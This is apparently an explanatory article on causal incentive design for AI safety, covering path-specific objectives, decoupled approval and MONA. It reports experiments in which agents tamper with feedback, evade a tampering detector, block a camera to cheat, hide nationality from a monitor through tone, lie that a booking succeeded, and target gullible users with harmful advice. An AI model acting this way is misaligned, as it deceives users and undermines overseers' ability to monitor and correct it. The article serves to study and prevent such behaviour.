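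Some of the exceptions to "almost all" matter here. If utility is the sum of the decision and a variable Y, and another variable X changes only the spread of Y, then X affects utility in individual cases but not average utility. No optimal policy depends on X, so an observer can learn nothing about X from the agent's behaviour.

Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment, which excludes the recommender and every other case with a control incentive on something in the world. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction. A shorter version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), shows how to extract the causal model. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its decision matches Y. To find the probability that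 Y = 0 when X = 0, we ask what the agent would do if X were set to 0 with probability q and Y were set to 1 otherwise. It should choose 0 as long as q times the unknown probability is above ½. If it switches at q = 5/7, the unknown probability is ½ ÷ 5/7 = 0.7. If a similar test for X = 1 gives 0.1, X must affect Y, because the two probabilities differ.

The method needs an agent that answers optimally for every such mixture and a designer who already knows the utility function and the variables next to the decision in the graph. For our small recommender, the designer would have to know beforehand that posts affect opinions and that opinions affect clicks, which are the two arrows the test is meant to find. The method is more useful for finding links in the middle of longer paths. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can pursue many different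 goals. It covers only fully observed environments, and it shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it.

Behaviour in a single environment reveals much less. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works in its training environment, where the first succeeds for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit the training data perfectly. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact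 condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. This condition is easier to meet when the new situation was common in training.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, find a similar limit on training for honesty. They use causal influence diagrams to describe an AI that reads weather measurements and answers questions, including some about sunshine, which its developers can't observe. An honest system reports what it believes, but another system might report whatever the evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both earn full reward and differ only later, when an evaluator would be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. They add that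 this applies equally to non-agentic predictors such as Scientist AI.

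## How does a path-specific objective remove an incentive?

A causal influence diagram can show that a recommender gains clicks by changing its users' opinions, but drawing the diagram doesn't remove the incentive. The designer can't just delete the arrows either, because posts do change opinions and opinions do affect clicks. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar et al.) instead changes what the agent maximises. The agent gets no credit for any reward that its actions produce through the part of the world the designer wants to protect, such as users' opinions.

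### Delicate and stable states

The method is meant for states of the world that are delicate, which means both subtle and manipulable. A state is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a state may be hard to reward:

- There may be no correct ranking of its possible values, or it may be unethical to write one down, as with political views.
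- A ranking may exist, but the designers may not trust themselves to describe it.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. If the delicate state is the program that calculates the reward, an agent that rewrites the program can also remove the penalty for rewriting it.
- The law may forbid the reward. Paying an agent to move the price of a share could be market manipulation.
- The designers may want to leave the matter to another part of the system, much as judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

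Leaving the delicate state out of the reward isn't enough, because the agent may still find it useful, as the recommender does with opinions.

Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if somebody fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. Similarly, a program that makes people type a confirmation before it deletes their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop anyone who wants the files gone.

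Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions. A single example of harm can show that a state isn't stable, but they know of no general way to prove that one is. (In their simulated recommender, even randomly chosen posts changed users' preferences somewhat.)

### Effects along chosen paths

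The objective uses a definition from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001). Pearl considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to get rid of the headaches and needs to know whether the drug would still be effective. To find out, it would have to give each patient the drug while keeping their aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug. Giving every patient the same amount of aspirin would answer a different question, because some take it for other reasons.

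Suppose a drug works for a patient only in combination with aspirin, and the patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. The patient recovers if treated. But if we give the drug and keep aspirin at the amount the patient would have taken without the drug, which is none, the drug does nothing. Its whole effect therefore runs through the aspirin.

A path-specific effect extends this to any set of causal paths. As *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) explains, variables on the chosen paths behave as if the cause had its new value, and along all other paths they behave as if it still had its baseline value. Take a small model with these equations:

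Z = 2X

W = Z + X

Y = Z × W

Raising X from 1 to 2 raises Y from 2 × 3 = 6 to 4 × 6 = 24, so the total effect is 18. To calculate the effect along the path X → Z → W → Y, we let Z rise to 4 but keep the old X in the equation for W, which gives W = 4 + 1 = 5. We also keep the old Z in the equation for Y, which gives Y = 2 × 5 = 10. The effect along this path is therefore 10 − 6 = 4. No experiment that just holds Z constant would produce this number, because Z has to change in the equation for W and stay the same in the equation for Y.

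In general, let g be the set of arrows on the chosen paths, x* the baseline value of X and u a setting of the background variables. Pearl replaces the function f<sub>i</sub> that determines each variable with

f<sub>i</sub>(pa<sub>i</sub>(g), pa<sub>i</sub>*, u)

Here pa<sub>i</sub>(g) stands for the direct causes whose arrows belong to g. The remaining direct causes take the values pa<sub>i</sub>* that they would have had in the same case u if X had been x*. The path-specific effect is the change in Y in this modified model when X goes from x* to x.

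### From an effect to an objective

Let A be the agent's action, Z the delicate state and U the utility. The designer chooses a default action ā, such as showing apolitical posts, and keeps only the causal paths that avoid Z. This means cutting the arrow from the action to Z, and also the arrows to Z from anything else the action affects. Z then stays at Z<sub>ā</sub>(u), the value it would have had under the default action. The path-specific effect of an action a is

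U<sub>a, Z<sub>ā</sub></sub>(u) − U<sub>ā</sub>(u)

The second term doesn't depend on a, so the agent can ignore it and choose the action that maximises

E[U<sub>a, Z<sub>ā</sub></sub>]

The path-specific objective is the utility of action a, calculated with the delicate state set to the value it would have had under ā. If the agent acts repeatedly, its later actions in the calculation come from the policy it expects to follow.

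In the recommender from the previous section, apolitical posts keep every user calm and earn 0.4 clicks each. Political posts anger half of users and earn 0.3 clicks from calm users and 0.6 from angry ones.

| | Ordinary objective | Path-specific, default apolitical | Path-specific, default political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical post | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Political post | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

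When apolitical posts are the default, the system scores political posts as if every user were calm, so it shows apolitical posts. The path-specific objective makes the agent maximise the counterfactual utility used to test for a control incentive.

The agent no longer has a control incentive over Z, because in every case u, Z<sub>ā</sub>(u) is the same whatever the agent does. The equal outcomes condition holds exactly, but only within the agent's calculation, since posts still change opinions in the real world.

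The last column shows why the default matters. If the default is political posts, the system assumes that half of its users will be angry whatever it does, and angry users click on political posts. It therefore shows political posts, which angers half of its users even though it has no incentive to anger them.

### Pushing a person into a river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes so long that the ice cream is worth only 1 when the agent arrives. The short path yields 10, but a person is standing in the way, and this person's position is the delicate state. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward in itself but opens the short path.

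An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. A designer could prevent this with a penalty of 11 for pushing, which would reduce the agent's return from 10 to −1. But path-specific objectives are meant for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty, so Farquhar and colleagues use the penalised return only to judge the results.

The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay where they are now. While the person is on the path, the short path earns 0 in this calculation even after a push, and the long path earns 1, so the agent takes the long path.

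However, the objective doesn't penalize pushing. In the game as stated, pushing the person and then taking the long path would also earn 1 in the agent's calculation. Any penalty for delay would break the tie in favour of leaving the person alone, but the agent would push if doing so saved it a little time.

Farquhar and colleagues also test a path-specific agent that has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. Sometimes it accidentally pushes the person into the river. Because the river is now the person's current position, the agent expects 10 from the short path and takes it.

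| Agent | Behaviour | Average return | Average return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Takes the short path after an accidental push | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The third agent's higher return of 1.43 comes from its accidents, which lower its penalised return. Once the person is in the river, the agent would only lose another 9 by refusing the short path. The agent can take the short path then only because it updates the person's assumed position at every step. If it kept assuming the original position, it would take the long path even when the short one was open.

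### Choosing what would have happened

A default action is enough for a single decision. Over many steps, the designer must choose a baseline, which determines how the delicate state develops in the agent's calculation. Farquhar and colleagues describe three such baselines.

| Baseline | Value the calculation uses | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What would happen if the agent followed some other policy from now on | A simulation of the whole system |
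| State | The result of a rule for how the state normally changes | Knowledge of its normal development |
| Fixed | The present or initial value | A record of that value, and little natural change |

Suppose people become more interested in politics before an election, regardless of what a recommender shows them. A recommender with a fixed baseline would plan for last month's level of interest. A state baseline could include the expected rise, and a policy baseline would include it if the simulation covered elections. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most accurate of the three and treat the other two as approximations of it.

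With any of these baselines, the assumed value must not depend on the agent's current action, even indirectly. If the calculation used the opinions that each post would actually produce, political posts would score 0.45 again, and the agent would be optimizing the ordinary objective.

Such a dependence can be hard to see. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks. This recommender has such a dependence if its designers fit the prediction model to past clicks, which *Discovering Agents* describes as common practice. If posts had changed users' opinions differently, the designers would have fit a different model, and the system would have learned to choose different posts. The system therefore adapts to its own influence on opinions, although its causal influence diagram contains no path from opinions to utility.

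*Discovering Agents* adds a node to the graph for the mechanism behind each variable, such as the way users' opinions respond to posts. An arrow from that mechanism to the one that produces the predicted clicks shows that the predictions depend on how opinions respond. Path-specific objectives need the same check, because the argument that they are safe relies on the path test.

### Why experiments can't settle the score

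The basic difficulty already appears in Pearl's drug example, where nobody can find out how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken without treatment, short of testing the same patient twice. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) uses the term "cross-world" for comparisons like this, which combine what happens under one action with what would have happened under another.

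Experiments can sometimes get around the problem. For a single decision, and if no hidden factor affects both opinions and clicks, the designer can calculate

Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Z = z | do(ā)) × E[U | do(a), do(Z = z)]

The two factors come from separate experiments. One measures users' opinions after the default post, and the other measures clicks on post a by users with given opinions.

This fails over several steps. Suppose today's posts affect users' loyalty to the service, which in turn affects their later opinions and clicks. The designer wants to protect opinions but is happy for the system to earn loyalty by serving people well. The path-specific objective then requires two values of loyalty for the same user, because clicks must be computed from the loyalty that post a produces and opinions from the loyalty that the default post would have produced.

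Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable W a "recanting witness" if the cause affects W along a chosen path, and W affects the outcome along both a chosen path and an excluded one. It has this name because W behaves as if the cause had one value along one path and a different value along another. Avin and colleagues prove that experiments can't determine a path-specific effect if there is a recanting witness, but can if there is none and no hidden factor affects two variables at once.

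The AIDS drug AZT, for example, can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so experiments can't show how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without it. But experiments can show this for painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through them.

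A small version of the recommender shows that experiments can't always determine a path-specific score. Post a and the default post each make half of users loyal. Loyal users change their opinions, and a user clicks exactly when they are loyal and their opinions have changed. Either post therefore gets clicks from half of users. If both posts make the same half loyal, the path-specific score of post a is ½. If they make opposite halves loyal, the score is 0, because no user who is loyal under post a would change their opinions under the default. Every experiment would give the same results in both cases.

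A simulator, unlike an experiment, can run the same case twice. The designer draws a set of random numbers, runs the simulation with the default action and records the delicate state. The designer then runs it again with the same random numbers and action a, but overwrites the delicate state with the recorded values. The average utility over many such pairs is the path-specific score. This assumes that the simulator correctly represents how each individual would have responded to both actions, which experiments can't confirm. Two simulators could fit all the experimental data even though one scores post at ½ and the other at 0. Stronger assumptions about the form of the equations can also help. Avin and colleagues note that if every equation is linear, experiments can determine path-specific effects even with a recanting witness.

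The designer can avoid this assumption by drawing the opinions at random from their distribution under the default post, independently of everything else. This gives a score of ½ × ½ = ¼, which may not be the true path-specific effect in either case. But the drawn opinions don't depend on the agent's action, so the agent still has no incentive to control them. Uncertainty about the exact effect can therefore lead the agent to choose worse posts without restoring its incentive to manipulate opinions.

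### Earlier proposals as choices of baseline

Farquhar and colleagues use this framework to reinterpret several earlier designs. Each protects some delicate state by calculating the reward with a substitute value for that state.

Uesato and colleagues' *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) studies agents that learn from a supervisor's approval and could tamper with the feedback. An ordinary approval agent asks for feedback on the action it takes. A decoupled agent asks about a different action, drawn separately from the same policy. If the action it takes corrupts the feedback, any undeserved approval goes to the other action, so training doesn't reward the tampering.

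Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) train a group of recommenders and keep moving each one to a different set of users, so that other recommenders then serve the users it has changed. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each recommender returns to the same users after a fixed number of steps, so moving it weakens its incentive to change users but doesn't remove it. The method also works poorly over many steps because the sets of users become less alike.

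| Proposal | Delicate state | Substitute value |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that produces the feedback | Its response to a separate action from the agent's own policy |
| Counterfactual reward functions and uninfluenceable learning | The reward function | What it would have been under a default policy |
| Reward for predicted clicks | The user's preferences | The original preferences |
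| Optimising the current reward function | The reward function | Its present value |
| Moving recommenders between users | The users' preferences | Those of users whom other systems have served |
| Ignoring effects through a channel | The channel, such as an off switch | Its distribution under the agent's chosen behaviour |

Everitt and colleagues' version of counterfactual reward functions makes the extra assumption that the reward function can't directly affect the rest of the world. The channel objective mostly covers single decisions and, unlike Farquhar and colleagues' approach, doesn't distinguish the delicate part of the world from the rest.

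An agent that optimises its current reward function has a fixed baseline, so, like the agent in Holtman's car factory, it does not prepare for a change that everyone can see coming. A policy baseline that included the expected update would let the agent prepare, but the designer would have to predict what people would do if the agent followed the default policy. All these designs also rely on stability, a dependence that Farquhar and colleagues say earlier work had not acknowledged.

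### Which effects count

*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) contrasts agents that try to avoid change with agents that don't try to cause it. A penalty for changing the delicate state produces the first kind, because it creates a new causal path from the action through that state to the utility, and with it a new control incentive. For example, if an agent lost reward whenever the person by the river left their original position, it would have a reason to stop them from walking away. An agent with a path-specific objective has no such reason.

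The objective also does not require any average to stay the same. Suppose half of a recommender's users are calm by default and the other half are angry. A certain series of articles would swap their moods, so half of users would still be angry. Users who are calm by default click on 60% of articles when angry and 30% when calm, while the others always click on 30%. The swap raises the average click rate from 30% to 45%. A rule that the expected share of angry users must not change would allow the swap, and so would a rule that the whole distribution of moods must not change. A path-specific objective calculates clicks using each user's default mood, so the articles still score 30% and the system gains nothing from the swap.

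A path-specific agent, however, can break such rules freely. Suppose a new kind of article gets 0.5 clicks from every user, calm or angry, and also makes every user angry. With apolitical posts as the default, the new article scores 0.5 and an apolitical post scores 0.4. The system shows the new article because people like it, and the share of angry users rises from 0 to 100%. The system has no incentive either to anger users or to avoid angering them, so their protection depends on assuming that their opinions are stable.

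## What happened when these designs were tried on learning systems?

Most of the agents in the earlier examples know their environment and choose the best policy for it. A trained system finds its policy by trial and error, so its behavior depends on the training procedure as well as the objective. Researchers have tried several causal designs on such systems, first in small simulations and later on language models.

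### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the second method in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. They call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the system wouldn't learn to act on it no matter how long it trained.

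In one prediction test, a program guesses two random numbers at each step. Both average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be 0 at the next step. If the numbers have a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by 1 at the next step. A program trained by gradient descent to reduce only the present error learned to guess 0, as intended.

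Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training. This method trains many copies of a program in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies their learning settings. Programs in large populations often learned to guess above 0.5, although they were still trained to reduce the same error. Selection had favoured programs whose earlier guesses made later numbers easy to predict, just as a company that tested forecasters on real banks would keep the one whose forecasts caused bank runs.

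In a cooperation test, an agent plays against its own previous action and should care only about its present reward.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated at the last step | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected at the last step | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward, so the agent should defect. Population-based training often made it cooperate, even when selection was based on the reward from a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent that usually cooperates has probably just done so, and so scores about 0, while a habitual defector scores about −0.5. In effect, selection favors cooperating now because it is evidence of having cooperated on the previous step. In three of five runs, Q-learning without any selection made a similar mistake and cooperated 80% to 90% of the time.

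Context swapping was meant to hide the incentive again. It moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever competitor arrives next. This brought behaviour in both tests close to what it had been without selection, though agents in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The researchers also built a simulated news service. Its users become more interested in any topic they are shown, and they visit more often if they like what they see. Selection among 20 recommenders made accuracy rise faster, but also made users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Selection increased these shifts only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so a weak system might pass a safety test because it can't yet exploit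 its users. Context swapping, which had worked in both small tests, did not work here.

### Scoring recommenders by unaltered preferences

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on the same simulated service. They treated users' preferences as the delicate state but left the recommenders free to win users' loyalty. The simulation had 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 environments. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and the researchers repeated it with 100 random seeds.

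Each recommender was a small neural network that learned by gradient descent. Every ten steps, population-based training replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best, and only this replacement stage used the path-specific score. The researchers tried all three kinds of baseline: fixed (users' initial preferences), policy (the preferences that random recommendations would have produced) and state (a rule that slowly strengthens each user's preference for their favourite topic).

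All three slowed the drift of preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline doing slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary scoring, users' loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping looked better at first because it slowed learning. It later made the recommenders more accurate and ended with more drift, because accurate recommenders keep showing people the same topics, and people in this simulation grow fonder of whatever they see. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

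The experiment supports a fairly narrow claim. Path-specific scoring could remove only the drift that selection added, because gradient descent kept rewarding accurate recommendations. The researchers could also calculate the baseline preferences exactly because they had the equations for how users respond, which nobody has for real people.

In a smaller experiment, described in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained an agent to play a war game in which it is strong with probability 0.9. An opponent who can't see its strength attacks if the agent retreats and holds off if it defends. The agent gets 2 for avoiding an attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. An honest agent averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and one that always defends averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, so ordinary training teaches the agent to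 bluff. The path-specific objective ignores the effect of the agent's move on the opponent, which leaves only the reward of 1 for the appropriate move. The agent trained on it was honest, which lowers its average reward in the game from 2.9 to 2.8.

In another game, the agent knows a number and earns reward only through another player's guess, which depends on what the agent reports. The path-specific agent learned nothing here, because blocking any gain from deceiving the other player also blocked any gain from informing them. Sahbane and colleagues also tried a "shield" that rejects any new policy it finds deceptive, and the shielded agent learned the best honest policy in both games. But the shield checked every possible situation, which is practical only in games this small.

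### Feedback that an agent can corrupt

In decoupled approval, an agent learns from feedback on an action drawn separately from the one it takes. This removes a causal path from an action to the feedback on that action, without requiring a model of how people respond.

Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for honest work and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. An agent that asks about the action it takes gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent tampers with probability p, the extra 10 arrives with probability p whichever action it asked about. On average, honest work therefore gets 1 + 10p and tampering gets 10p, so honest work is ahead by 1 for any p.

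A bonus that is the same on average for every question doesn't affect which action the agent learns to prefer, because the expected training update is linear in the feedback. This holds even though individual pieces of feedback remain corrupt.

The argument fails if the bonus depends on the question. If tampering adds 10 only to feedback about tampering, honest work gets 1 and tampering gets 10p, so training favours tampering once p is above 0.1. An agent might create such a bonus by persuading its supervisor that tampering is a good idea. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* acknowledges that the assumption of a uniform bonus is too strong for many real settings.

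The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. An agent reads its feedback from the distance between two blocks, which it can also push or throw. The results are averages over two training runs.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, which the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
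| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

An agent trained on the true reward gains nothing by moving the blocks, but it still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. An agent trained using decoupled approval with a policy gradient, which directly adjusts the probability of each action, disturbed them just as often.

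Most of the improvement came from approval itself. These agents try to maximise approval of each action separately, so they have no reason to seek out the blocks. Without decoupling, they collected apples as intended and tampered only when they came across a block on the way. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

Penalising detected tampering did not help. The detector stopped 98% of episodes when tested on an ordinary agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

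The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so it could already identify good actions. A human supervisor would have to work out whether each action is good, including actions the agent never takes.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Nobody appears to have published a large-scale test of a path-specific objective on a current language model. One obstacle is choosing the causal graph, since *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that it is often ambiguous which variables and arrows describe a particular training setup. The designer would also have to estimate what a rater would have believed if they had read a default reply instead of the one they saw.

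MONA replaces later rewards with an overseer's estimate of each action's usefulness. It needs less information because it cuts paths according to time, and the order of an agent's actions is known. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model far weaker than those of late 2026.

In the programming task, the model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns reward for correct tests, even if they aren't thorough, and then for code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code that passed them. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate tests. Both methods used the same feedback, and the researchers ran each ten times. They had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something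 to improve, which makes the task less realistic.

In the loan task, the model rewrites an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the nationality in its tone. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant.

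To check whether nationality caused the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and ran the model again. Testing individual cases this way can reveal an influence that total approval rates would miss. The change greatly reduced the ordinarily trained model's performance but hardly affected the MONA model's. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid the information. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can produce a hidden code, but it provides less evidence about whether monitoring causes one.

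The last test of MONA used a grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. MONA agents pushed in one box, as intended. The further ahead the researchers let an agent plan, the more likely it was to block the camera.

Another version of the loan task confirmed that the overseer's estimate must not depend on outcomes. The researchers estimated the value of each rewritten application by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision. The model being trained learned to write in a tone that influenced the frozen copy, and nationality again affected the decisions.

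It is still unclear how well an imperfect overseer would do. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the original data that an ordinary neural network agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes in the grid, while a MONA agent with a perfect overseer never cheated. Heath then trained overseers from examples. The best agent trained with one of these overseers never cheated either, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Its training lasted 1,536 steps, while the original experiments ran for about a million. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating here is weak evidence of safety.

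Even with a good overseer, agents trained with MONA miss strategies that nobody can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues mention AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also can't prevent one-step tricks, such as writing code that returns the tests' expected answers. Because MONA reduces performance, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers of 2025 systems to try better monitoring first.

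Carroll and colleagues give a further reason not to rely on short horizons alone. In one of their examples, an assistant can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first conspiracy theory gives a reward of -100, because he dislikes it, but each later one gives a reward of 100. The assistant benefits from this only if it plans at least three steps ahead. Clickbait has the opposite pattern, since it raises a user's engagement immediately and reduces their trust later. A system that plans one step ahead will use clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it. MONA's overseer could subtract the expected loss of trust from the reward, but only if the overseer foresees it.

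Their paper is theoretical and compares eight objectives for a system serving people whose preferences change. It groups path-specific objectives with those that score outcomes by the preferences a person would have developed without the system. Each of the eight can either encourage harmful influence or be so cautious that the system may do nothing.

### Models trained on users' approval

A model can manipulate a user in a single reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already received safety training, and the conversations were one or two turns long. Within a few rounds of training, it began to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When a booking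 tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through. Larger models from the Gemma-2 family also learned harmful behaviour.

The researchers then varied how many users rewarded such replies in the therapy conversations. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and treated everyone else properly. It could still recognise them when the descriptions did not say they were gullible. If a model gives harmful advice only to these users, at most 2% of its users receive it, so a limit on the average effect could easily miss it. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

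Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. Like the bettor who can't see the coin, it can only use strategies that work on average. Personalisation removes this protection because the model's input then includes information about who the user is.

The researchers' remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. When they let the model reason before replying, it nearly always justified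 harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

All of these users were simulated, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides evidence from human evaluators. Models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also trained models on a reward that depended only on whether answers were correct or programs passed all their tests. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because the explanations were less convincing. Evaluators' beliefs do not affect this reward, so training does not reinforce changing them. Developers can use this reward only for questions whose answers they can check.

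Studies from 2026 disagree about how much sycophantic models harm real users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) cites experiments in which a single conversation with such a model left people with more extreme political views and less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research finding that users are unlikely to notice the sycophancy. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that advice from a measurably sycophantic model on average brought people's choices closer together, and made them more accurate where there was a right answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the convergence. The study warns that the results might be worse on subjects tied to people's identity, such as politics.

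Flattery distorts the training signal even if it does little harm on average. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) warns that users may rate a response highly because it agrees with them, whether or not it is accurate. A model trained on such ratings has an incentive to agree with its users in every reply, and MONA does not remove that incentive.

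## Can an agent with no incentive to influence something still harm it?

A path-specific objective removes a recommender's incentive to change its users' opinions, but it protects those opinions only if they are stable against actions not aimed at them. Farquhar and colleagues point out that some behaviour can always harm a delicate state. In practice, stability is a matter of degree, and designers can judge it only by observation.

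Stability is more plausible for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that calculates a reward. Farquhar and colleagues think political preferences may be fairly stable too, but they also describe how this could be wrong. The content that most interests a user, given their present views, might also radicalise them. A path-specific recommender looks for interesting content, so it would find this content without aiming to radicalise anyone.

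Testing the system with random actions could miss this. Suppose 5 of 100 available articles radicalise their readers, and readers are also most likely to click on these five. A recommender that chose at random would show a radicalising article 5% of the time. One that maximised clicks, scored by users' original opinions, would always show one. A better recommender would find these articles more reliably and so do more harm. The state therefore has to be stable against an agent that is optimising for something else, which may happen to go together with harm. Farquhar and colleagues call such harms incentivised side effects and leave them for future work. (In their simulated news service, preferences drifted even under random recommendations.)

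### Two swords and a mace

These side effects can occur even when the system calculates its objective correctly. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued in 2021 that a system which learns from data may also miscalculate its objective and continue to manipulate people much as before.

In one example, an algorithm for a mobile game chooses each new player's opponent and earns whatever the player then spends. One way to raise spending, described in a patent, is to match the new player with a stronger one who carries an expensive item. The new player loses, blames the loss on not having the item, and buys one.

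To remove the incentive to distort how players rank the items, the designers reward the algorithm for the purchases it predicts the player would make with their original ranking. The prediction uses the new value of anything else that the match changes, such as the player's knowledge of the game.

Suppose the game sells a longsword for 5 and a flashier sword for 20, and new players know that the two are equally good. A player who loses to a longsword still believes this and buys the cheaper one. A player who loses to the flashy sword overrates it and pays 20. Both players learn that swords are useful. The algorithm scores a match against the flashy sword by predicting what a player would buy after learning that swords are useful but still believing the two are equally good. Its data include many such players, those who lost to a longsword, and they spent 5. Both matches therefore score 5,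 so the algorithm can't raise its score by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

Suppose a mace replaces the flashy sword. It also costs 20 and is as good as the longsword, but fighting with it takes different skills. A player who loses to a mace therefore overrates it and also starts to learn those skills.

| Opponent's weapon | Ranking after the match | Skill learned | Actual spending | Score if ranking determines spending | Score if skill determines spending |
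|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Unchanged | Sword | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mace | Overrates the mace | Mace | 20 | 5 | 20 |

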